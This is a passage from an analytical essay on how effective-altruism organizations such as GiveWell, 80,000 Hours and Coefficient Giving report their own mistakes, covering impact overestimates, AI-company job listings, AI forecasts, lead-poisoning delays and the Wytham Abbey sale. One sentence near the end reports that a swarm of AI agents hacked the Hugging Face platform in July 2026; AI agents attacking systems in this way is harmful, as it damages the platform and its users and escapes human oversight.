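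A tally of results also cannot show whether the fund chose well. But the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives some of the fund's reasoning for its grants, published before anyone knew how they would turn out, which is better evidence than most organizations leave. A more thorough reviewer could compare that reasoning with what happened. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his.

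### Are mistakes pages a sign of honesty?

A mistakes page is good evidence of honesty only if honest organizations are much more likely to keep one than dishonest ones. That may have been true when the practice was new. Suppose that 40% of honest organizations had a page then, and 10% of dishonest ones. An observer who initially thought an organization was equally likely to be honest or dishonest would be 80% confident that it was honest after learning it had a page. If the practice becomes normal and the figures rise to 80% and 60%, the same observer should be only 57% confident. For an organization without a page, the observer's confidence should fall to 33%, compared with 40% before.

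Publishing a mistakes page has become fairly common within effective altruism. Giving Green's *Our Mistakes* (2022) credits other organizations in the movement as its inspiration, and Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* repeats CEA's reasons for having a page almost word for word. An organization can copy the format without becoming more candid, and may benefit from copying it, as Good said of the failure reports and as GiveWell promised charities.

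The critics' best argument is that the organization itself decides what counts as a mistake, how serious it was and when it ended. The audit found that CEA was too generous to itself on all three. A reader who sees dozens of entries may assume that the list is nearly complete.

But some entries make the organization that publishes them look bad. GiveWell admitted in 2018 that it was keeping most of its reviews of possible programmes private, and said it planned to make progress in 2020. It posted no update until 2023, when it acknowledged the gap. In November 2025 it reported that 22 pages explaining its grants were still unpublished more than three months after approval. A charity interested only in its image could have quietly dropped the entry. CEA also made itself easier to criticize, because the auditor could quote its own descriptions of many problems and show where those descriptions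 fell short. So even an incomplete page can be useful if somebody checks it.

An organization can also give up some control over which criticisms it faces by deciding what to examine before it knows what it will find. GiveWell now does this through "lookbacks", in which it compares how grants have gone after two or three years with what it originally expected. In one of the first, GiveWell (2025) reviewed a $17 million grant for vaccinations in Nigeria and raised its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness. Within two weeks of publication, it found an error in its calculations and publicly corrected it.

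GiveWell has also had its staff look for flaws in the case for its four top charities. Clark (2025) reported in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that they found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell thought that fixing these might add $5 million to $40 million in new grants in 2024 and cut a similar amount from others, out of about $325 million. At least one of the four mistakes, a failure to account for people who were already getting the same help elsewhere, is on GiveWell's mistakes page under "smaller issues".

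## 80,000 Hours' list of mistakes

On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours lists errors made between 2012 and 2022, ranging from unanswered emails to advice that may have helped someone lay the groundwork for dangerous technology. Many entries describe what staff knew when they made a decision, which gives readers some basis for telling bad decisions from bad luck. But the page has little on the organization's biggest strategic choices and nothing on pointing people towards jobs at AI companies.

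### Nothing newer than 2022

In an earlier version of the page, 80,000 Hours described the list as "not exhaustive" and said it might add more. It now says that it no longer actively maintains the page and last updated it in early 2023. Somebody must have edited the page since then, because it now calls one funder Coefficient Giving, a name the funder adopted in November 2025. But the newest entries are from the review of 2021 and 2022.

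80,000 Hours writes that it still learns from its mistakes "internally", and it refers readers to its organisational reviews. The next review (80,000 Hours, 2025) covers 2023 to mid-2025. Its main headings include a new chief executive, a stronger focus on artificial general intelligence and a change in marketing, but none covers mistakes. In earlier years, the marketing change might have been on the list of mistakes. The team cut back on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact, and 80,000 Hours describes this as a pivot. That may be fair, since paying to find out whether advertising works can be a good decision even if it turns out not to.

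The reviews have become shorter too. 80,000 Hours' older index, *Evaluations*, said the organization shared all its evaluations "so that others can learn from our mistakes". The newer index, *Organisational reviews*, describes everything from before late 2025 as the "original, more in-depth reviews". The first of the newer kind, *Half-year update*, opens with a forthcoming book and the organization's growth to 50 staff. 80,000 Hours was not fundraising when it wrote the 2025 review, so the long lists of mistakes may have been partly for donors. If so, it was most open about its errors when it was asking for money, which would fit the evidence that admitting fault can reassure investors.

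### The causes it gives

The page has 52 entries, counting each separately titled mistake, each bullet point under "Smaller mistakes and issues", and each item labelled "Mistake" in the oldest reviews. The table sorts them by cause, using these rules in order:

1. If 80,000 Hours says that something was not a mistake, the entry goes under "not a mistake".
2. If the problem was that people had the wrong idea of its views or services, the entry goes under "misunderstanding", even if 80,000 Hours blames its own writing.
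3. Otherwise, the first cause it gives decides. A shortage of staff or staff time, including illness, is "lack of capacity". Another company or its software is an "outside party", but CEA is not.
4. All remaining entries go under "own decision", including those that give no cause.

| Cause | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision | 30 | All those not listed below |
| Misunderstanding | 11 | Its focus on AI; confusing web forms; jobs outside effective altruism; services it does not offer; career capital (twice); "talent gaps"; staff comments online; earning to give; replaceability; personal fit |
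| Lack of capacity | 7 | Coaching backlogs in 2014 and 2017; late accounts in 2017; a delayed book and missing career reviews in 2016; operations problems in 2012 and 2013 |
| Outside party | 2 | A private podcast feed that strangers could find; six months of unanswered emails |
| Not a mistake | 2 | The Typeform data breach; slow growth in the most valuable career changes |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the book was late partly because a new employee took longer than expected to settle in, which is only loosely a lack of capacity. But even if five or six entries moved to other categories, 80,000 Hours' own decisions would still be by far the most common explanation it gives.

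80,000 Hours also accepts some of the blame for all 11 misunderstandings. It denies a mistake or blames an outside party first in only four of the 52 entries, and in both outside-party cases it also names things it could have done better. This is very different from the average shareholder letter. However, the page is called "Our mistakes", so staff who thought a failure was bad luck would usually have had no reason to include it. The count is therefore weak evidence of how 80,000 Hours explains failure in general.

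Most of the causes are also easy to fix. Staff should have planned in more detail, delegated more, or tested something sooner. Lack of diversity was harder to fix. In 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that it had first flagged this problem three years earlier but had made little progress, and that its core team had grown from three white men to seven. It also found misunderstandings hard to prevent, and called them partly an unavoidable result of spreading complex ideas to a mass audience.

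Those misunderstandings recur throughout the page. Readers took 80,000 Hours' advice on career capital (skills and credentials that will be useful later) as a reason to go into consulting. Others picked up an oversimplified idea of replaceability, the argument that if you turn down a job, someone else will do it anyway. 80,000 Hours worried that this had led people to turn down jobs at good organizations, and that its early content had suggested it was fine to take harmful jobs for their indirect benefits.

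In 2014, 80,000 Hours discovered another misunderstanding. Many people at an effective altruism conference saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours wrote that this impression had been hard to avoid, partly because "the press loved to focus on it", but that it could have done much more to correct it.

But the press got the idea from 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd, who led the organization for ten years, described its 2011 launch in an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022. The founders thought a philosophy paper on earning to give could make the news, and as Todd remembered it, their early colleague Niel Bowerman pitched it to a university press officer. Their message, that bankers who donate could do more good than doctors or charity workers, got them onto one of Britain's biggest radio programmes. Todd also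 recalled that half of the founders' first talk was about other careers, but nobody remembered that part. So the page is probably right that earning to give was never the whole message, but it was the part the founders chose to publicize.

### A data breach and a missing sign-up box

80,000 Hours uses the term "ex ante" twice on the page, once to reject blame and once to accept it.

In July 2018, a data breach at Typeform, which hosted some of 80,000 Hours' web forms, affected some of its users. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had noted in a security audit that it was storing sensitive data with Typeform despite having little trust in the company's security team. It looked into alternatives and decided that moving was not worth it. 80,000 Hours does not think this was a mistake given what it knew at the time, but adds that "others might disagree".

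Whether staying was a mistake depends on how likely a breach seemed in 2017, how much it could have hurt users, and how much work moving would have taken. 80,000 Hours gives no figures for any of these. If moving would have taken a week, even a 5% chance of leaking sensitive data might have justified it. If it would have taken months and the alternatives were hardly any safer, staying was reasonable. 80,000 Hours also had a conflict of interest, because it would have done the work of moving while its users bore most of the risk of a breach.

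The other case is the newsletter. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the sign-up appeal from its homepage, expecting to lose mostly subscribers who would not read the emails. When it checked about eight months later, it found that people who had signed up through the homepage opened emails about as often as everyone else. Sign-ups had been about 40% lower during those months, a loss equal to about three months of normal sign-ups. Peter Hartree, who led the technical work, concluded that he had been overconfident, and that not analysing the data before the change or soon after it was a mistake even given what he knew at the time. 80,000 Hours added that it perhaps should have dealt sooner with Hartree having too many responsibilities.

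Both decisions turned out badly, so 80,000 Hours was not simply labelling every bad result a mistake. It distinguished them by how staff made the decisions. In the Typeform case they had investigated the options, whereas nobody had looked at the newsletter data, which was easy to check. This is the right kind of distinction, but it is also convenient for 80,000 Hours, because the newsletter error mostly hurt the organization itself, while the data breach hurt other people, who might have wanted compensation or at least an apology.

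In its entry about the podcast, 80,000 Hours was harder on itself than it had been over Typeform, even though its own audit had warned it about Typeform. It lets guests ask for cuts before it releases an episode, and it kept the rough versions on a private feed. Libsyn, which hosted the feed, had wrongly told 80,000 Hours that listeners could not find the feed by searching, and some people downloaded an episode that included material the guest had asked to remove. 80,000 Hours was unsure what it should have done differently given what it knew, but it still listed three possible errors of its own, including trusting Libsyn.

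### Impact figures that were twice too high

80,000 Hours used to measure its success largely by counting people who changed their career plans because of its advice. It scored each change by its likely value, on a scale that eventually ran from 0.1 to 1,000. After the 2018 review, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people with the highest-scoring changes in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role than 80,000 Hours had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact on these changes by a factor of two.

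Whether people would have changed careers anyway makes a large difference. Suppose ten people say 80,000 Hours changed their career direction, but five already had friends in effective altruism and would have made the same change without it. 80,000 Hours then caused five changes, at twice the apparent cost per change. When staff reviewed their actual records, five changes that had scored 100 or more no longer met their standard.

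80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found out about in 2019. It was also an ex ante mistake, although 80,000 Hours didn't call it that, because Cotra uncovered the problem by asking questions that 80,000 Hours could have asked itself. One of its best-known ideas, replaceability, had taught readers to consider what would happen if they didn't take a job, but 80,000 Hours didn't ask often enough what would have happened to those readers without its advice.

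Several of the related errors 80,000 Hours found also made its work look better than it was. Its confused ideas about opportunity cost probably inflated its cost-effectiveness, and its case studies often sounded more optimistic than it intended. A year earlier, it had reported a scoring error that went the other way. Staff had gradually become stricter about which changes deserved a score of 10, so the 2018 count for that group was about 20% too low. The organization found this underestimate itself, while an outsider found the large overestimate. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with people checking disappointing figures more carefully than flattering ones.

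Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours. This supports the CEA director's argument for relying on boards and funders instead of public evaluations. A funder can get names and phone numbers that a stranger on a forum can't, and people may answer its questions more carefully. But 80,000 Hours had already published the inflated figures, and readers had no way to find the error themselves, so it deserves credit for telling them. It spent about a year of one employee's time on two new evaluation systems, and admitted that one was still unfinished and that many donors had not found the old scores useful.

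### Too much about AI, then too little

From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours gave readers the impression that it cared about AI and hardly anything else. One forum post in November 2019 described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early in 2020, a staff member informally polled several people who knew the organization well, then asked colleagues for their actual views. The outsiders thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly than staff did, relative to its other long-term priorities. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community to work on AI as staff did.

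80,000 Hours responded by publishing longer lists of other problems and careers, and a podcast episode discussing doubts about effective altruism's focus on AI. It avoided blunter measures, such as a post saying that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because an earlier post about earning to give had caused readers to overcorrect.

80,000 Hours may have overcorrected anyway. In a note dated July 2022, it wrote that its recent content had probably understated how important it thought AI was. The note appears at the top of the entry about the opposite error rather than in its own entry. 80,000 Hours does not estimate how much harm the understatement did, though some people who read its website between 2020 and 2022 may have chosen fields other than AI because of it.

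Both admissions are about communication. 80,000 Hours compared its actual views with what readers thought they were, but did not discuss whether those views were right. By 2025 it had made AI its main focus, and its update on late 2025 described a new chapter of its career guide as explaining why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. If that is correct, readers in 2019 were wrong about its views but had a better idea of the right priorities than its staff did. The misleading impression would then have happened to push people in a useful direction. Staff could reply that AI was less urgent in 2019, or that they had less evidence of its urgency then.

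### Dangerous biology

80,000 Hours lists a one-on-one call before 2019 in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person who had asked for advice went on to publish research to further their career, and later regretted it because they thought it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

80,000 Hours describes this incident in about 65 words. It gives no reason for the bad advice and does not say whether it has changed how advisers handle the subject. It devotes more than 400 words to web forms that nobody was monitoring, including a list of its fixes. The brevity may be deliberate, since more detail could identify the person or draw attention to the research. But 80,000 Hours could have described any new checks on advisers without doing either.

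Even so, admitting this error is better evidence of candour than anything in the entry about forms. Hardly anyone outside the organization could have known about the call, and a group that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe has a strong reason to hide that it may have slightly increased that risk. Research on attribution predicts that organizations will prefer to admit small errors. The page does list dozens of those, but it also lists this error, the inflated impact figures, and the decision to present the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as a role model.

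### Jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours runs a job board, which has included positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sending talented people to those companies could do more harm than every error on the mistakes page combined if the companies are making a catastrophe more likely, or it could be the best thing 80,000 Hours has ever done if safety staff there prevent one. The page doesn't mention the decision to list these jobs. Its entries end before the main dispute over that decision, and 80,000 Hours still believes that some of the jobs do a lot of good, so it would have been odd to call listing them a mistake.

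80,000 Hours' changes of mind are visible outside this list. The 2023 version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many" roles had high potential to reduce the risks from AI, and listed the chance to influence a lab's approach as an advantage. A year later, 80,000 Hours rewrote the article, now called *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), to say that "some" roles had this potential. The new version no longer listed influencing the company's culture as an advantage, and said it probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. It also warned that the overwhelming majority of roles seemed likely to speed up progress towards powerful AI, and endorsed a rule of thumb, with exceptions, against work whose main effect is to speed up that progress.

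Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that "events in the intervening year" had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. This explanation, which attributes the change in advice to outside events, is partly convincing. Until May 2024, few outsiders knew that OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. But the worry that safety-minded recruits would help fuel a race was not new. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an earlier critic published a message sent to 80,000 Hours staff nine months earlier. It argued that OpenAI's rapid scaling had led Google and others to compete, that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way, and that the job board gave applicants no warning. 80,000 Hours may have had good reasons to disagree, but its staff had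 been told about the problem.

The dispute became public in mid-2024, when another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, had apparently delivered much less, and had disbanded the team when its leader left. Former employees said they had lost confidence in the company, and a former board member said its chief executive had misled the board. The critic accepted that some people might still do good work there, but only if they had unusual skill and knew what to expect, which a job board can't select for.

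The person who runs the job board agreed with much of this, including that OpenAI had been manipulative, and said they had lost confidence that it would prioritize safety. But they argued that the board was a list of opportunities, not an endorsement of employers. Since the news in May, 80,000 Hours had listed OpenAI jobs only if they were in information security or direct safety work. The person also argued that security was worth supporting even at a reckless company, because a stolen model could end up with someone worse.

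Other commenters disputed the claim that a listing was not an endorsement. One argued that anyone suited to safety work at OpenAI would already have heard of the company, so a listing mainly pushed hesitant people towards applying. Another thought that readers would inevitably take a job board from 80,000 Hours as a recommendation, and suggested a separate section for employers it could fully support. A third disagreed, saying that 80,000 Hours should recommend whichever jobs it thought best, provided it was willing to criticize the employer harshly.

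80,000 Hours also played down its old policy of deliberately listing non-safety jobs. The person who runs the job board said that it used to include OpenAI roles that were "more tangentially safety-related", which made it sound as if the board had only defined safety a little loosely. But a few months earlier, in February 2024, Benjamin Hilton had explained on behalf of 80,000 Hours that working in a lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing those roles. A commenter quoted Hilton's explanation in reply.

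In this exchange, the only thing anyone at 80,000 Hours called a mistake was an outdated disclaimer on the listings, which the person who runs the board soon rewrote. As on the mistakes page, the admitted error was about communication and was easy to fix. The argument about the underlying strategy has continued. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole movement had grown too close to AI companies.

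### Forecasts that Todd had recorded in advance

Todd has since assessed himself by checking his own forecasts, which leaves less room for rewriting the past. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including his, with what happened. In March 2025, he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, with rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He judged that about three of these forecasts were on track and three or four were too slow. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel, where he had to give formal numbers.

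| Question | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high, but within his range |
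| AI solves a major open mathematics problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | OpenAI published an AI solution to one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026 |

A fifth numerical forecast, about the share of work tasks done with AI, also fell within Todd's range. He counted three of the five as hits and the two test-score forecasts as misses. The test-score forecasts are better evidence of a real error than the 7% forecast, because both were far too low on questions where most other forecasters had been even lower. The 7% forecast looks worse, and Todd called it "woefully off", but events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen.

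Todd gave two main causes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge. Second, he had misread how test scores rise. He now thinks progress follows a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. This was an ex ante mistake, because he could have worked it out from scores already available.

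Readers can check this account against a record made before the results came in, which they can't do for most of the mistakes page. The panel had set the questions and recorded his answers, so he could not forget the bad ones or misremember how confident he had been, as Fischhoff's subjects did after Nixon's visits. He also had to report the answers he got right, which a mistakes page leaves out.

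But this mistake was easy for Todd to admit. He has spent years telling people that AI deserves more attention, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. His error was that he hadn't believed it enough. He also pointed out that his forecasts had been better than most. It would have been harder to admit that AI had progressed too slowly to support his argument.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in *AI 2027*, their widely read scenario of very rapid progress. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Although their predictions were on record, they still had to choose how to score them. Averaging the original results by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and they explained why they preferred the lower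 figure.

Todd's forecasts were about AI, so they can't show whether 80,000 Hours gave good advice, but advice can be tested in a similar way. During the 2024 dispute, the person who runs the job board said it would count against listing a team at OpenAI if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. More than two years later, anyone can look up what those teams have published.

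## Coefficient Giving's annual letters

Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours, discusses its mistakes in letters that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, publishes each March. Most of the mistakes he admits in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 letters involve doing too little or acting too late. A funder that hopes to grow would rather admit to these mistakes than to wasting money, but they may also be its most serious ones.

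### Failure accepted in advance

Holden Karnofsky set out the thinking behind the letters in *Hits-based giving* (2016), when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the possible benefit was large enough. He would consider two $1 million grants equally good if one was certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as in venture capital. One of his models was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution.

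This approach excuses most failures in advance, because a grant with a 10% chance of success will probably fail even if it was a good idea. Karnofsky also defended several habits that critics often take as signs of bad judgment. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts, expect to justify every grant fully in writing, or go to great lengths to avoid conflicts of interest. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he did not want to stop friends from advising him or asking for funding. He feared that stricter rules would screen out the best opportunities.

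Some things would still count as mistakes under this approach:

- funding a project without seriously studying the arguments against it
- ignoring how much damage a project could do in the worst plausible case
- claiming more certainty than the evidence supports, or deceiving people
- paying for something that another funder would have paid for anyway
- missing a grant that would have been a hit.

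Karnofsky warned against the first four. The last follows from the arithmetic in his example, where a failed grant wastes $1 million that could have prevented 500 deaths, while overlooking a grant that would have succeeded fails to prevent 5,000 deaths.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether staff made one of these mistakes on a particular grant, but a large set of grants is easier to judge. If every grant has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that ten grants will all fail, but only a 1% chance that 44 will. Open Philanthropy was making hundreds of grants a year by 2023, so a full count of hits and misses would soon show whether its staff were too optimistic. Months after Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study along these lines. Berger's letters describe many hits but don't give a full count of hits and misses.

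### A slow start on lead poisoning

*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) discusses three mistakes at length. The first concerned lead, which damages children's brains. An estimated half of children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels high enough that the World Health Organization recommends action.

Open Philanthropy had been considering work on lead exposure since 2019, and commissioned a report that came out in 2021. It took another two and a half years to commit to the problem, and made only three grants on it in the meantime. At first, staff reasoned that GiveWell "had it covered". In July 2022, the person who had led GiveWell's work on lead joined Open Philanthropy, where staff spent the next nine months on further studies that kept supporting the case for action. In March 2023, they were about to look for someone to run the work, but postponed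 the search until a review of the whole budget was finished six months later.

Berger wrote that each of these decisions "seemed reasonable" in isolation, but that together they were a mistake. This can happen when people weigh the value of more information against the harm from one short delay and never add up the delays. More research is only worth waiting for if it might change the decision, and each study that supported the case made it less likely that the next would overturn it. The later delays were therefore probably mistakes even given what was known at the time. The first is easier to defend, since Karnofsky had advised staff to hesitate before funding anything that suited another funder.

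Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's chair and one of its two main donors, expressed the same regret. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, she pointed out that the harm to children is irreversible and said "that one stays with me". By the time Berger wrote about the delay, though, Open Philanthropy was already planning to do much more, and within a year it had raised $104 million for a joint fund on lead. He was admitting an internal fault that he was already fixing, the kind of admission that investors rewarded in the studies of company reports.

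### Hiring too slowly, or spending too fast

Berger also thought that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics. Its grantmaking in these areas grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff running the programmes only doubled. As a result, Berger wrote, it had too few people to pursue new opportunities when public interest in AI surged. He had also nearly missed the chance to hire the person who now managed all this work, but a colleague alerted him.

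The same figures could point to a different mistake. Each staff member was handling at least three and a half times as much money as before, so Open Philanthropy may have been giving money away faster than they could check where it was going. Elsewhere in the letter, Berger wrote that he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding for catastrophic risks before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. But he did not ask whether Open Philanthropy's staff shortage had led it to make bad grants.

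### Wytham Abbey

The most notorious of these grants paid for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and retreats. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) to buy, renovate and run it. If the house turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives, Effective Ventures could sell it and use the proceeds for its own running costs.

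Berger defended the Wytham Abbey grant but not his own part in it. In 2022, FTX was promising huge sums for work on catastrophic risks, so Open Philanthropy set a lower bar for its own grants. After FTX collapsed, it raised the bar, and the grant no longer met it. Berger did not think this alone was a big problem. He argued that if a funder's expected resources halve and all its past grants still look worthwhile, it was being too cautious before. That is good reasoning if the original expectations were reasonable, but Berger also called Open Philanthropy's forecast of FTX's future giving very wrong in hindsight.

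He wrote that his own mistake was not objecting to the purchase when he was co-chief executive. He had thought it wasn't his place to stop it because it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He had not foreseen that people would mock the house as an "effective altruist castle", or that this would hurt the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. This was probably a mistake even given what he knew at the time, because buying a manor house predictably looks bad when the buyer belongs to a movement that urges people to make every donation count.

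Few leaders blame their own judgment so directly while still in charge. But Berger oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on global health and animal welfare at the time, so he was admitting that he had failed to stop a grant made by the other side of the organization. The mistake he described was also about how the purchase looked, and he did not say whether the house had been worth £17.3 million even under the old bar.

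In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Oliver Habryka suspected that bad publicity had driven the decision to sell the house, which was probably only partly true. Max Daniel, who had evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy, replied that his recommendation to sell rested mainly on cost-effectiveness. He judged that the house's running costs clearly outweighed its benefits under the new bar, although it would have comfortably met the old one. Publicity was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three. He also said that if the house had looked more cost-effective, he would have spent more time on the publicity problem and might still have advised against funding it.

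Daniel called the affair "basically" a tragic story, in which "events beyond the control of anyone involved" had pushed a well-run project below the bar. Effective Ventures quoted this verdict with approval when it completed the sale in November 2025. But bad luck doesn't explain everything. One of Daniel's main considerations was that the number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited which events the house suited, which could have been known before the purchase. A commenter whom Open Philanthropy had consulted about the decision admitted to originally underestimating staff and maintenance costs, and said there had been somewhat fewer excellent events than hoped. By Daniel's account, these problems would not have ended the project if the bar had stayed the same.

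The house sold for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). *Guy Raveh's Quick takes* put the loss at about £9 million, because Effective Ventures had paid just under £15 million. The sale price shows how weak it was to argue, as some people did at the time of the purchase, that the money was not really gone because a house is an investment. Berger did not know the sale price when he wrote his 2024 letter, and he did not return to the subject in March 2026, in his first letter after the sale.

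### Too little money for AI safety research

A year after the Wytham letter, Berger (2025) discussed technical AI safety, which includes alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to it in 2024. Berger thought this spending was "too slow" and that the organization was now "playing catchup". He gave two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its search for an experienced outsider to lead the work had failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier spending on technical research, and had not recognized quickly enough that better AI models were making such research more useful. He added that it had probably also been too slow to hire people to work on protecting AI models from theft, despite recognizing early that this was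 important.

Berger did not say which grants had disappointed him, though MIRI's secret programme and Redwood's text filter both fell short in the years when Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both organizations. Without knowing which grants failed and why, readers can't tell whether cutting back was a mistake at the time. Hits-based giving implies that many grants will disappoint, so cutting back because of a few failures may have been an overreaction. It may also have been a sensible response to evidence that the research was not working, and only become a mistake later, when AI models improved.

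Berger was much less sure what to make of politics. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, Congress had passed no significant AI law, and a well-organized lobby against safety regulation had emerged. Berger admitted he had not predicted such strong opposition. He found it hard to say how much of it was inevitable, given how much money was at stake and how little public harm AI had done. But he wondered whether "safety advocates" had overstepped in avoidable ways, and noted that the first version of the California bill had turned some thoughtful people against regulation.

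This is a fair summary, and Berger did not blame industry for everything. But in the previous year's letter, written in 2024 when politics had been going better, he said that policymakers would probably have been slower to act on AI without Open Philanthropy's work to develop the field. After policymakers lost interest, he asked what advocates in general might have done wrong, although Open Philanthropy had funded several groups active in AI policy. Crediting his own organization for progress while attributing setbacks to a wider community is mildly self-serving.

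Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that the "slow start" was over. Technical AI safety giving had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The previous letter had put the starting figure at "roughly $50 million". Neither letter explains the difference, which may be due to rounding or to one letter counting money promised and the other money granted. Giving more than tripled from either figure.

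Berger credited the team with rising "to meet the urgency of the moment". That may be true, but the amount spent measures effort rather than results. In 2025, he had warned that it was not yet clear how the expansion would turn out, and a year is too short to tell whether the research helped.

In the same letter, Berger wrote that he was struck that people who expected AGI soon had been much more accurate than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had told himself that progress would not necessarily slow down, while "on some level expecting that it probably would". He had also doubted at first that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Berger directs over a billion dollars a year, and he was admitting to a repeated error on the question that matters most to his AI grants. He gave no dates or probabilities for his old predictions, so readers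 can't measure how wrong he was, though they can do this for Benjamin Todd's forecasts.

### Claims of foresight

Berger also takes credit for anticipating AI's importance. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, and that it could bring both great benefits and global catastrophe. Berger quoted this in 2025 and said that it and Open Philanthropy's early grants seemed "very prescient in hindsight". *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes him in September 2026 as saying that the early bets had "aged really well and look quite prescient".

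The claim has some substance, because Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. But the forecast itself is poor evidence of foresight. Karnofsky allowed up to a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036, so hardly any outcome could have proved him wrong.

Berger's own figures suggest that Open Philanthropy did not act very strongly on that foresight. Technical AI safety received about 7% of the money it directed in 2024 and about 15% in 2025. It spent more on AI through its other programmes, such as AI policy and training for people entering the field. The claims that it was very prescient about AI and that it was years late in funding the research fit together only if it saw the problem early and then failed to keep up with it.

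Many of the people who had the foresight have also moved on. Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time, and three of the longest-serving staff working on AI strategy left in 2025. The two people with the most influence over Coefficient Giving's grants today acknowledge that they were persuaded late. Berger was sceptical at first, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she had not fully felt her colleagues' urgency about AI. She drew the reasonable lesson that donors should trust the staff who know most. Given who has moved on and who now has the most influence, the early bets on AI are weaker evidence about Coefficient Giving's present judgment than about its past judgment.

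Individual successes pose a similar problem. Berger's best example in the 2026 letter is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was some students' side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving used it as an example of important grantees that "didn't start off looking that way at all". This is candid and fits the theory of hits-based giving. But if staff could not tell that MATS would stand out, its success is mostly evidence for making many small grants, and only weak evidence that staff are good at choosing between them.

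Redwood is another example. Its text filter fell well short of its goal, but a funder that had judged Redwood by that filter would have given up too soon. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. According to Smith, Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Too little, too late

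| Letter | What Berger says went wrong | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Acted slowly on lead exposure | Too little |
| 2024 | Hired too slowly for work on catastrophic risks | Too little |
| 2024 | He did not object to the purchase of Wytham Abbey | Too much |
| 2024 | Expected far too much money from FTX | Too much |
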